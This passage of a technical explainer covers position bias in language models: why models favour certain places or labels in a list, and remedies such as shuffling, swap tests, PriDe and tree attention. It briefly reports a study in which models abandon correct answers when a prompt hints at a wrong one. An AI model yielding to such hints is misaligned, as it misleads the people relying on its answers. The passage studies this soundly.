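Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this happens in general when a network consists only of masked attention. If $P_t(j)$ is the share of token $j$ in a later token's content at layer $t$, then for every token after the first

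$$P_t(j) \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The limit shrinks towards zero with every layer, and it shrinks faster for later tokens. In the end, only the first token counts. The proof relies on the fact that attention weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so the first token always reaches every other token by some route.

The first token of a real prompt is usually a formatting marker or the start of the instructions, so no candidate benefits from this final state. A choice depends on the order among the candidates before the network reaches that state.

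### The pull towards nearby tokens

Models also need information about where each token is, which they get from a position encoding. Many encodings weaken attention with distance. In the simplest kind, each step back multiplies the weight by $e^{-m}$, so a larger $m$ means a stronger focus on recent tokens. Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token $x$ places back is then roughly proportional to

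$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

The first factor counts the routes information can take through the layers, and it grows with distance. The second penalizes distance. Their product peaks at about $x = t/(e^m-1)$. With $m = 0.8$, the peak is about 8 tokens back for $t = 10$ layers and 41 tokens back for $t = 50$ layers. More layers therefore move the strongest influence towards the beginning of the text. Rotary encoding, which most current open models use, weakens attention with distance much more gently.

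Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small attention networks. Each network received eight items, each followed by a label, and then had to give the label of the item that matched a final query. During training, the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. They then tested the networks on pairs of sequences that differed only in the position of the correct answer. The networks still did better when the correct answer came first, and this advantage grew with the number of layers. Both position encodings reduced the advantage, but the simple decay reduced it more than the rotary encoding did.

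In another experiment, the match was always first or last during training. Networks with a position encoding learned to favor both ends and neglect the middle, while networks with only a causal mask learned to favor the beginning. Networks did not neglect the middle when the training data had no position bias or favored a single position. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* described the work as discovering the "root cause" of position bias, but the training data also played a substantial role in these results.

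### What changes in a real model

Influence does not collapse onto the first token in large language models. One reason is that they have residual connections, which add the result of attention to what a token already holds instead of replacing it. The three-token example shows how much this matters. These are the shares of the first, second and third tokens in the last one, in percent:

| Layers | Attention only | Half of each token's content kept |
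|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 17 / 17 / 67 |
| 2 | 61 / 28 / 11 | 32 / 24 / 44 |
| 3 | 79 / 18 / 4 | 45 / 25 / 30 |

With half of the content kept, the middle token has the smallest share after two and three layers. The first token would still dominate eventually, but much later.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how strongly each layer of a real model mixes in new content and used this to predict each position's influence. They compared the predictions with actual influence, measured by how much a small change to each token affects the predicted next word. In 30 combinations of models and text collections, the attention-only theory was off by 0.62 on average, meaning the predicted influence would have to move by 62% of the text's length to match the measurements. Their version was off by 0.09 and usually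 predicted strong influence at both ends and less in the middle.

The theory also correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons when the attention part of each layer was made stronger or weaker. This is good evidence that the architecture shapes the influence of positions. But the models were predicting the next word of ordinary passages, not choosing among options.

If the first application weighs more heavily in a model's answer, the model won't necessarily choose it more often, because the extra weight should help a strong applicant and hurt a weak one. Yin and colleagues found this pattern, with models choosing the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The extra weight of early tokens is a plausible explanation, though neither theory paper tests it.

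Measures of attention are an even less direct guide to choices. In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Ling and colleagues found that models pay more attention to the first and last items of a list than to those in the middle. However, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) warns that attention shows only where information flows, not how much a token affects the output. This is consistent with the mismatch between attention and choices in long lists.

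The mask also makes the position of the question matter. If the question comes after the list, the model processes every candidate without access to it. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that the timing of the question affects models and people in opposite ways.

### What the training task rewards

A preference for certain positions can also be a useful adaptation to the training task. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 items. When the models had to repeat the whole list in any order, they tended to start at the beginning. When they had to repeat only the last few items, they recalled the end of the list best. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks at once were worst at recalling items from the middle. Llama still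 recalled almost every item, but it started its answers from both ends of the list.

A recurrent network, an older design that reads text strictly in order, also favored the beginning of the list when trained to repeat the whole list. T5, which reads the list in both directions at once, did not favor the beginning after the same training. This suggests that reading in order matters more than the details of masked attention.

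In a further test, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the models' attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start, that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain. The preference for the beginning disappeared and the models got worse at repeating the whole list, but they could repeat the last few items as well as before. So the sinks help cause this preference, at least in models trained to remember lists, which is a different task from choosing the best item in a list.

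### Letters and answer places in the training text

Models may also prefer certain labels because those labels appear more often in training text. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that models tend to produce tokens that are frequent in their training data. For example, Lelièvre and colleagues write that "A" may be more common in English than "D". But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because they found models that avoided "D" without favoring "A".

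Correct answers may also be unevenly placed in published tests, and they certainly are in questions written by models. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that Llama models most often made A the correct answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models preferred B, and Gemini models preferred B and C. Nearly all the models made D the correct answer too rarely. Models trained on such questions could learn the same preferences. Letter frequency in English doesn't easily explain the differences between model families, because it should push all models in the same direction.

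The same study found that a model's internal activity while it writes a question can partly predict where it will put the correct answer, before it has written any options. The researchers then took questions for which Llama-3.2-3B had put the correct answer at A. They shifted the model's activity by the average difference between its activity for answers at B and at A. With the best settings, this moved the correct answer to B in just over 22% of cases. The preference therefore has an internal cause that researchers can partly control, but the experiment doesn't show how the model acquired it.

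### Reward models with preferences of their own

After learning from large amounts of text, a chat model is usually trained further with rewards for good answers. These rewards often come from a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judgment. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers from certain positions, the chat model could learn to choose those positions.

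Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They put the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, and counted how often the reward model gave it the highest score. The table shows how much this accuracy varied between the four positions, as a standard deviation in percentage points. The second number in each cell is the result after they removed the position signal from the model's internal activity:

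| Questions | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 27.7 / 4.3 | 10.8 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 7.7 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 17.2 / 16.0 |
| MMLU | 15.0 / 7.7 | 5.3 / 4.2 | 0.8 / 0.9 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.4 / 1.5 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.7 / 2.7 | 10.8 / 8.0 | 5.9 / 5.9 | 9.2 / 6.8 | 14.3 / 13.5 |
| BigBench | 19.8 / 10.9 | 6.1 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 3.8 | 2.4 / 2.2 | 6.1 / 6.9 |

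The position signal was estimated by comparing the model's average activity for answers at different positions. Subtracting the part of the activity that followed this difference greatly reduced DeBERTa's bias, which shows that the signal was an important cause of it. The subtraction had little effect on the other four models, so their bias must be stored in a more complex way.

DeBERTa, the only one of the five models without a causal mask, favored the last option, whereas the other four favored the first option over the last. This fits the idea that causal masks make models favor early options, but DeBERTa is also older and differs in many other ways. Its bias was the strongest of the five, so a model can have a strong position bias without a causal mask.

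Position bias doesn't require lettered options either. Fein and colleagues also listed the options in a sentence, separated by commas. On school math, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major ranking of reward models, had a 24.3-point accuracy gap between questions with the correct answer first and those with it last. Its gap on the other three sets was at most 3.1 points.

The study did not examine whether chat models pick up these preferences from reward models, and there are reasons to doubt that this is the main source. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. Most reward models also start out as language models, so they may have inherited their bias from the same source as the chat models.

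Some bias is present before post-training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) swapped two options for models it describes as only pre-trained. Accuracy changed by only 0.6 points on average, but Qwen3-14B's fell from 68.5% to 59.9%. The average understates the effect because positive and negative changes partly cancel out.

Some reward models compare two answers and can favor the first or second because of its position. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on a test with the answers in one order and 29.6 with the order reversed. This bias makes the rewards less accurate, but it wouldn't directly teach a chat model to favor a position, because the chat model writes each answer separately, before the answers are put in order. A chat model can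 learn to prefer certain places in a list only from prompts that contain a list.

Further training can also reduce a bias. The reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) at first favored the second of two answers, but its choices moved towards an even split as training continued.

A study of a related weakness suggests how the stages of training might interact. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads (small units that each direct attention in their own way) reversed 69% to 92% of these changes, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. The heads already existed before further training, and about 200 ordinary examples of assistant behavior were enough to make a model follow hints in a chat.

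The last stage of training strengthened the effect of the hints in 12 of 13 tests, even though its rewards came from automatic checks of the answers rather than a reward model. Position bias may develop in the same way, but the study didn't test it.

### The right candidate, the wrong number

A model can also pick the right candidate and then report the wrong number. This is most likely when the list has no printed numbers, because the model has to work out the candidate's position instead of copying the number next to it.

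Models often make mistakes when working out positions in a list. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words and asked which item was at a given position, or at which position a given item was, counting from the start or the end. In lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B named the right item 83.9% of the time when counting from the start but only 16.1% when counting from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27% of the time.

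With three worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B counted the list items correctly every time, and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B did so 96% of the time. Models don't always count this reliably. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that seven chat models often miscounted lists and made different kinds of mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model numbers the items as it reads, so it can directly look up a position counted from the start. To count from the end, it would have to subtract one position from another, which is harder for this type of network. Reasoning raised Qwen3.6-35B's average accuracy from 63% to 94% but did little for the two smallest models.

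Counting errors can look just like position bias. When Qwen3.5-4B had to count from the end, its answers clustered on a few positions, whatever the question was. Suppose a model always finds the best of ten unnumbered applicants, and the best applicant is equally likely to be in any place. The model reports places 1 to 5 correctly, but for places 6 to 10 it says "5" half of the time and is correct otherwise. Then 35% of its answers are "5", and its average answer is 4.75 instead of 5.5. A researcher would see a preference for the first half of the list, even though the model found the best applicant every time.

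The easiest way to check for reporting errors is to ask for the applicant's name as well as the number. If the two don't match, the model made a reporting error. Asking for more can change how the model answers, so reporting is also worth testing separately, by naming an applicant and asking for their position. The applicants' quality also helps distinguish reporting errors from a preference. A preference matters most when two applicants are nearly tied, while reporting errors should be about as common when one is clearly the best.

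Part of the early evidence for a preference for certain letters could also come from reporting errors, in which a model chooses the right option but gives the wrong letter. These errors were impossible when Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had models answer with the text of an option.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions, and some of these can be compared with the results on lists of different lengths and on reversed numbering:

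| Explanation | Short lists | Long lists | Reversed numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | early candidates gain influence | the same, more strongly with more layers | the effect stays at the front |
| Position encoding | late candidates gain influence | the same, and early ones lose | the effect stays at the end |
| Frequent labels | A or 1 gains | low numbers gain | choices move to the end |
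| Answer places in training tests | places that are often correct gain | no clear prediction | depends on whether the model learned places or labels |
| Reward models | depends on the reward model | no clear prediction | depends on whether the reward model favors places or labels |
| Reporting errors | few errors | more errors if the list has no numbers | few errors if the model copies the printed number |

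Reversing the numbering is the clearest test so far of whether models prefer certain positions or certain labels. When Lin and colleagues numbered long lists backwards, choices stayed near the front, so a preference for frequent labels can't be the main cause in those lists. The result is consistent with an effect of the causal mask, but also with any other explanation based on position, such as a habit learned from training data.

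The results on long lists are also a problem for Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory. If influence translated directly into choices, models should often pick candidates at both ends of the list. But in the diagnosis task with 160 candidates, all three models whose choices Lin and colleagues counted picked candidates in the last fifth least often. Either the extra influence of recent tokens mostly goes to the text after the list, or influence and choice are only loosely related.

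The prediction about layers has been supported only in small networks. Larger models usually have more layers, but they don't consistently show more position bias, perhaps because they are also better at judging the candidates. Architecture alone can't explain why models that all use a causal mask differ so much, or why Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose almost evenly from 48 song titles. Training must be able to cancel or reverse the advantage of early tokens.

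In logic formulas, the causal mask should favor variables that appear in the first clauses, whatever their numbers. Small numbers are more common than large ones in ordinary text, so label frequency should instead favor low-numbered variables wherever they appear. Shuffling the clauses and renaming the variables would separate the two effects. The model should rarely misreport the variable it chose, because it can copy the number from the formula.

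## What reduces the preference, and at what cost?

People who want to reduce position bias can have three different aims. A researcher who counts thousands of choices needs a fair average, so that no candidate gains from the order of the list. A recruiter who fills one job needs that one choice to be reliable. The developer of a software agent may want a model that gives the same answer in any order, because nobody will check its choices.

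Shuffling the list once before each request makes the choices fair on average but doesn't make any single choice more reliable. Suppose a model always picks the first of five applicants. After a random shuffle, each applicant has a 20% chance of being first, so the original order gives nobody an advantage. But each choice is now random, and the model passes over the best applicant 80% of the time.

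Sorting the options makes a model's answers repeatable, but they still depend on which order is used. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted the options alphabetically, so every shuffled version of a list produced the same prompt and the same answer. Sorting from Z to A instead changed 7.2% of one model's answers and 8.5% of the other's.

Asking the model to be fair doesn't seem to work either. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and to consider them without bias. Its recall spread on MMLU rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

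### Asking more than once

A program can make a single choice more reliable by asking the same question with the candidates in different orders and combining the answers. With two candidates, this is called the swap test and takes two requests. If the answers disagree, the program can declare a tie, ask a person or average the probabilities. For example, if applicant A gets a probability of 0.9 when listed first and 0.4 when listed second, A wins with an average of 0.65. Averaging largely cancels out the advantage of being listed first, because each applicant has been first once.

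Averaging over every possible order would remove the effect of order completely. Five candidates have 120 orders, but for 160 candidates the number of orders has 285 digits. Rotating the list takes only as many requests as there are candidates, but it keeps neighbors together. A candidate who comes right after a strong rival still does so in all but one of the rotations.

Two other methods suit long lists. The program can use a few random orders, collect the winners and have the model choose among them in a final round. Or it can hold a tournament in small groups, as in the materials search. The costs are:

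| Method | Requests, 5 candidates | Requests, 160 candidates | Candidates read in total, 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1 | 1 | 160 |
| All rotations | 5 | 160 | 25,600 |
| Five random orders and a final round | up to 6 | up to 6 | up to 805 |
| Groups of 5 | 1 | 42 | 201 |
| Groups of 20 | 1 | 9 | 168 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 20 | 25,440 | 50,880 |

The number of requests can be a misleading measure of how much the model reads, because a request with five candidates is much shorter than one with 160. For 160 candidates, groups of five take 42 requests, but the model reads only a quarter as many candidates in total as it does when given the full list in five random orders. Grouping by fives has no effect on a list of five, because the only group is the whole list.

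None of the practical methods makes the answer fully independent of the original order. Teng and colleagues found that shuffling the original list once changed 2.3% to 3.0% of the answers, even when they averaged over all rotations. When a method uses a few random orders, drawing different ones can also change the answer.

### Two remedies for 160 candidates

Lin and colleagues tested random orders and grouping on the long lists in which models had favored early candidates. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA with 160 candidates:

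| Method | Accuracy | Requests per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 57.5% | 1 | 2.46 |
| Random orders and a final round | 76.5% | 5.76 | 8.74 |
| Groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.04 |

Grouping used more requests than random orders did, but it was faster because the computer could process many short requests at the same time.

Random orders help because they give the right candidate several chances at a good place. In a single random order, a candidate has a 20% chance of being in the first fifth of the list. With five random orders, the chance of being there at least once is 67%. If all the orders produce the same winner, no final round is necessary. Otherwise the right candidate has to beat the other winners, so

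$$\text{accuracy} = P_{\text{only}} + P_{\text{several}} \times A_{\text{final}}$$

Here $P_{\text{only}}$ is the share of questions on which the right candidate is the only winner, $P_{\text{several}}$ is the share on which it is one of several winners, and $A_{\text{final}}$ is the model's accuracy in those final rounds. In longer lists, the right candidate was more often one of several winners, so overall accuracy depended more on the final round. Adding more random orders helped only up to a point, after which accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

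Grouping has a different weakness, because a candidate that loses in an early group is eliminated. The 42 requests are exactly what groups of five require, over four rounds. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 95.3% of HotpotQA lists with five candidates. If every round were that easy, the right candidate would survive all four about 82% of the time. The actual figure is 71%, probably because the other candidates in later rounds have all won a group already. Larger groups mean fewer rounds, and Lin and colleagues found that groups of 10 or 20 consistently did better than smaller ones. Groups of those sizes also need only 19 or 9 requests, so the table probably understates how well grouping can work.

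The figure of 76.5% for random orders is in doubt. Lin and colleagues repeated the method with five random seeds, using the same model, task and list length, to check whether the result depended on the particular orders drawn. They report an average of 54.38%, which is 22 points lower and also below the result for a single request. They mention no difference in settings that would explain the gap. The number of questions probably differed, since five runs of their usual 200 questions would give 1,000 answers, and 54.38% of 1,000 isn't a whole number. But a different sample is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A single request scored 62.2% on a sample of 1,000 questions, and the random orders would look even worse compared with that score.

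The gain from random orders on this task is therefore uncertain. On the diagnosis task, MIMIC, both remedies raised accuracy by roughly 20 points, which suggests that they work. In the materials search, grouping helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Correcting for a measured preference

If a model has the same preference on every question, a program can measure it once and then remove it by calculation. This is the idea behind PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023. PriDe takes a small share of the questions, usually 5%, and asks each one in all rotations, so that the content cancels out and only the preference for the letters and their places remains. For letter $d$, with $P_r(d)$ as its probability in rotation $r$, the estimate is

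$$\text{prior}(d) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{r=1}^{K} \ln P_r(d)\right)$$

PriDe averages this estimate over the sampled questions. On all other questions, it divides each letter's probability by the estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{corrected}}(d) \propto \frac{P(d)}{\text{prior}(d)}$$

Suppose a model gives the labels A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, then 0.5 each after the two options swap places. The geometric means are 0.63 for A and 0.32 for B, so the estimated prior is 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. On a new question, the model gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Dividing by the prior gives 0.9 and 1.2, which rescale to 43% and 57%, so the corrected answer is B.

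With four options, PriDe needs 0.95 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 requests per question, compared with 4 for all rotations. With 160 candidates, it would need almost 9. On ARC, a set of school science questions, PriDe reduced the recall spread of 20 models by an average of 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Using all rotations reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points.

PriDe can't correct a preference that changes from question to question, such as GPT-4o-mini's preference between two résumés, which reversed as their quality fell. A newer test suggests that this problem is common. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) applied PriDe to a small model that returns a probability for each option without writing text. They measured the gap between its average accuracy and its worst-case accuracy, the share of questions it got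 right in every order they tried. PriDe widened the gap from 10.4 to 12.5 points. They conclude that most of the model's sensitivity to order is specific to the question. PriDe did the most harm on the smallest sets of questions, where its estimates were probably too noisy.

*SCOPE* also measures the preference but then moves the correct answer instead of adjusting the probabilities. It gives the model thousands of empty questions with random letters as options and counts how often the model chooses each position. If position $i$ gets a share $p_i$, the correct answer to a real question goes there with probability

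$$q_i = \frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}$$

If a model chose four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, the correct answer would appear in those positions 12%, 16%, 24% and 48% of the time. A model that guessed according to that preference would be right only 19.2% of the time.

Placing the answers at random is enough to equalize lucky guesses, the stated purpose of this method, because any habit, however strong, then leads to the right answer 25% of the time. *SCOPE* goes further and gives biased models a lower score for guessing than unbiased ones. It also requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it can make a test stricter but can't help anyone choose an applicant.

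### Training on shuffled lists

Training a model on lists in random order reduces its position bias but doesn't remove it. In tests by Teng and colleagues, shuffling the list once changed 11.9% of Gemma 4 12B's answers and 20.0% of Qwen3-8B's before this training. After three passes through the training data, with a new random order each time, a shuffle still changed about 6% of each model's answers.

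Liu and colleagues saw a smaller benefit. Four passes over the same examples, in a new order each time, reduced the gap between average and worst-case accuracy only from 10.4 to 9.5 points, and average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of tasks fell from 59.5% to 57.1%. Four passes in the same order widened the gap to 14.2 points. Shuffling therefore helped, but repeating the examples seems to have undone most of the gain.

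PA-GRPO, a more elaborate training method described in *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (He, Zheng and Han, 2026), rewards consistency directly. It shows a model the same question with its options in several orders and gives extra reward for choosing the same option each time. Another method averages a large model's answers over all orders and trains a small model to reproduce the average in a single pass. Both methods require a lot of computation during training but add none to each later choice.

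### Making the model blind to order

The order of the options affects a model's answer through each token's position number and the causal mask, which lets later options attend to earlier ones. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting, which removes both effects. If the question ends at position 50, every option starts at position 51, and tokens in one option can't attend to any other option. If the longest option has five tokens, the text after the list continues at position 56 and can attend to everything before it. Attention computes a weighted sum, which is the same in any order, so reordering the options can't change the answer.

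The method needs no training, but it gives the model a kind of input it has never seen and prevents it from comparing options as it reads them. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy was usually within the range of variation that reordering the options causes. The loss can be far larger on newer chat models. Teng and colleagues measured accuracies of 48.1% for Gemma 4 12B and 50.9% for Qwen3-8B with this method, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for the same models after training on ordinary lettered lists. Brown and McIlroy (2025) report in *Order Independence With Finetuning* that training on the new format can recover some of the loss.

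PINE, the method in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024), also works without training but uses bidirectional attention between the options. It assigns their positions by relevance instead of by their order in the prompt.

In tree attention, the options branch off from a shared question, much as in Set-Based Prompting. Liu and colleagues compared it with other remedies on their small model, a version of Qwen3-1.7B. The averages below cover seven sets of tasks. The last column gives the typical time for a choice among 151 options:

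| Method | Average accuracy | Gap to worst case | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 10.4 points | 41 |
| Two random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 points | 81 |
| Eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | 268 |
| Shortlist, then rotations | 68.5% | 0 | 2,768 |
| Options read without the question | 60.5% | 0 | 170 |
| Tree attention, added after training | 66.8% | 0 | 44 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | 44 |

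Each doubling of the number of random orders reduced the gap by about 30%. If that continued, reducing it to one point would take about 90 orders. The shortlist method, which follows a design by Huang and colleagues, scores each option separately and then rotates only the best ones. It removes the gap, but the model has to process 14 to 32 times as much text.

Models are much less accurate when they process the options without the question, especially if the question asks which option is *not* true. Tree attention avoids this problem by letting each option attend to the question. Training with it removed the gap without lowering average accuracy and took almost no extra time. It is the best method in this comparison for anyone who can train their own model.

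However, a model that is sensitive to order can still be the better choice for someone who cares mainly about average accuracy. A larger tree-attention model with 4 billion parameters scored 74.3% in every order. The slightly larger d3-mini, which is sensitive to order, averaged 78.9%, though it was right in every order on only 72.7% of questions.

Prism-1, the model by Teng and colleagues, isolates the options completely. For each one, it computes the probability that "yes" or "no" answers the question of whether this option is correct, and uses the score

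$$s = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

The usual rule then turns the scores into probabilities. If the odds of "yes" are 4 to 1 for one option and even for another, the first gets 80% and the second 20%. Adding a third option can't change the ratio between these two, but it can in other systems, including some that ignore order. When Teng and colleagues added an option that falsely named another option as correct, Set-Based Prompting followed it on 55% of questions with one model and 31% with the other, while Prism-1 never followed it.

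Prism-1's accuracy was 79.5% with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen, close to that of the same models trained on ordinary lists. It did about four points worse on a type of task that wasn't in its training data.

These changes require access to the model's internals. Users of most commercial models can only change the prompt or ask more than once.

### When the order means something

All of these methods assume that the order of the options doesn't matter, and none can recover information lost in shuffling. For example, "none of the above" makes sense only in relation to the other options, and "both A and B" becomes wrong when those letters are assigned to different options. He et al. warn that methods for ignoring order fail in such cases. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that handle images and text, therefore reorders options only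 if the expected answer stays the same.

A list can also be in order of merit, like the knapsack solutions that a search program had sorted before a language model saw them. Shuffling such a list would remove the useful information in its order along with the bias. The simplest fix is to write each candidate's rank or score next to it before shuffling. The model can then still use that information, and position no longer favors any candidate on average.

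Logic formulas are harder to handle because their variables are scattered across the clauses, leaving no separate options for a mask to isolate. A program could instead rename the variables and shuffle the clauses several times, ask the model for a splitting variable each time, and translate the answers back to the original names. If the original numbering separated main variables from auxiliary ones, the prompt would have to include that distinction in words.

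A simple vote would often fail, because repeated runs of Erata and colleagues' trained model rarely agreed, even without renaming. Trying each proposed variable and keeping the one that simplifies the formula most would be better. Asking five times would also take longer. Choosing variables took 9.4% of the trained model's time, and making five requests in a row for every choice would raise that share to about a third.
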